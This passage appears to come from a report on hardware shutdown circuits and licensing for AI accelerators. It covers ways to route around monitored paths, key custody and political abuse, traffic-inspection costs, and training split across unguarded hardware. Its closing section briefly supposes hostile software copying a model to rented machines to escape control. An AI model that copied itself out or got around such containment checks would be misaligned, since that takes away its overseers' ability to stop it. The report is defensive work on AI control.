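The 2024 memo said that a concentrated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research and cited a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. There seems to be no public example of a complete, independent shutdown circuit guarding AI accelerators in service, although the circuit's parts are all ordinary industrial components.

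### Going around the monitored path

Critics object that an attacker will use a path that the circuit doesn't monitor. With embedded blocks, the attacker could write a program that uses only unguarded parts of the chip. Petrie proposes checking the layout to make sure that several blocks control every route. With an interlock, the attacker could solder a new connection to the accelerator, which the enclosure has to prevent.

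At the scale of a building, the extra path might be a hidden cable or a radio. Cankaya and colleagues say their whole design depends on there being no other path out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on monitoring with off-the-shelf parts, likewise makes guards, access controls and inspections a precondition. These answers are sound, but they make security depend largely on the people who protect the circuit rather than on the circuit itself.

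### Who holds the switch?

An off-switch that works on thousands of accelerators is itself dangerous. The chips would stop permanently if somebody destroyed every copy of the key that signs licences, and the switch would be useless as protection if somebody stole it. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the key in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together.

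Licences that last for days would also keep the chips running through a network failure, but they would make shutdown slower. If each licence lasts a week, withholding the next one may take a week to have any effect, so licences can't replace a fast trip like the guard's.

Political abuse is harder to prevent. A country that imports its accelerators may not accept that another government can turn them off. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, often the model for such plans, cannot remotely disable a nuclear plant. One proposed remedy is to require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments.

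If licences need signatures from all five governments in a group, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing. If three signatures are enough, a shutdown takes three refusals, but three governments can authorise work that the other two consider dangerous. Petrie and Aarne suggest guaranteeing a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke. That would limit the harm from abuse, but it would leave a dangerous system running slowly, and nobody could repair a flaw in the guaranteed part without the owner's cooperation.

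The guard avoids most of this because it has no remote switch, but the owner can remove it, so it gives outsiders no assurance.

### Keeping up with data-centre traffic

Inspecting an accelerator's data requires an FPGA to handle much more input than measuring its power does. A modern network controller handles 800 gigabits a second. To keep up, an FPGA running at 50 MHz would have to take in 16,000 bits at every clock edge. At 500 MHz, it would still have to take in 1,600.

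Encryption adds to the cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate what share of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the traffic on each of its links:

| Link | Traffic per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the host and wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| To neighbouring accelerators | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| To the accelerator's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

They guess that developers might tolerate 1 to 2% of extra cost in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it. Guarding the outer links therefore looks affordable, but guarding the memory does not, unless dedicated circuits encrypt more efficiently. Checking only a random sample of the data would reduce the work further.

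Moving the device to the edge of the data centre also helps, because much less traffic passes through there. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration to cost less than the engineers' time, which might be a small team for a few months. They have not yet shown that the device can run fast enough. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have built traffic filters that run at 100 gigabits a second, so further engineering can probably close the gap.

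### Work moving to unguarded hardware

A safety circuit cannot stop a job that runs on other hardware. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM's training, about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could be split into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations, each below a reporting threshold. Companies have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models.

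The usual reply is to track the chips. Few factories can make advanced accelerators, so governments could register each chip and inspect the places that use them. Ansari warns that production may not stay this concentrated until the hardware is developed. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft plan for checking AI agreements between rival states, objected that governments and companies could conspire to build data centres hidden from inspectors. The author agreed that the problem was very important but treated it as outside the plan's scope because its solutions seemed more political than technical.

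A company guarding its own machines has an easier version of the problem because it knows which accelerators it owns and can put a guard on each. It must also stop hostile software from copying a model to rented machines, which a power limit cannot do. Stopping this requires control over the network connection, and a guard could help by cutting that connection as well as the power when it trips.
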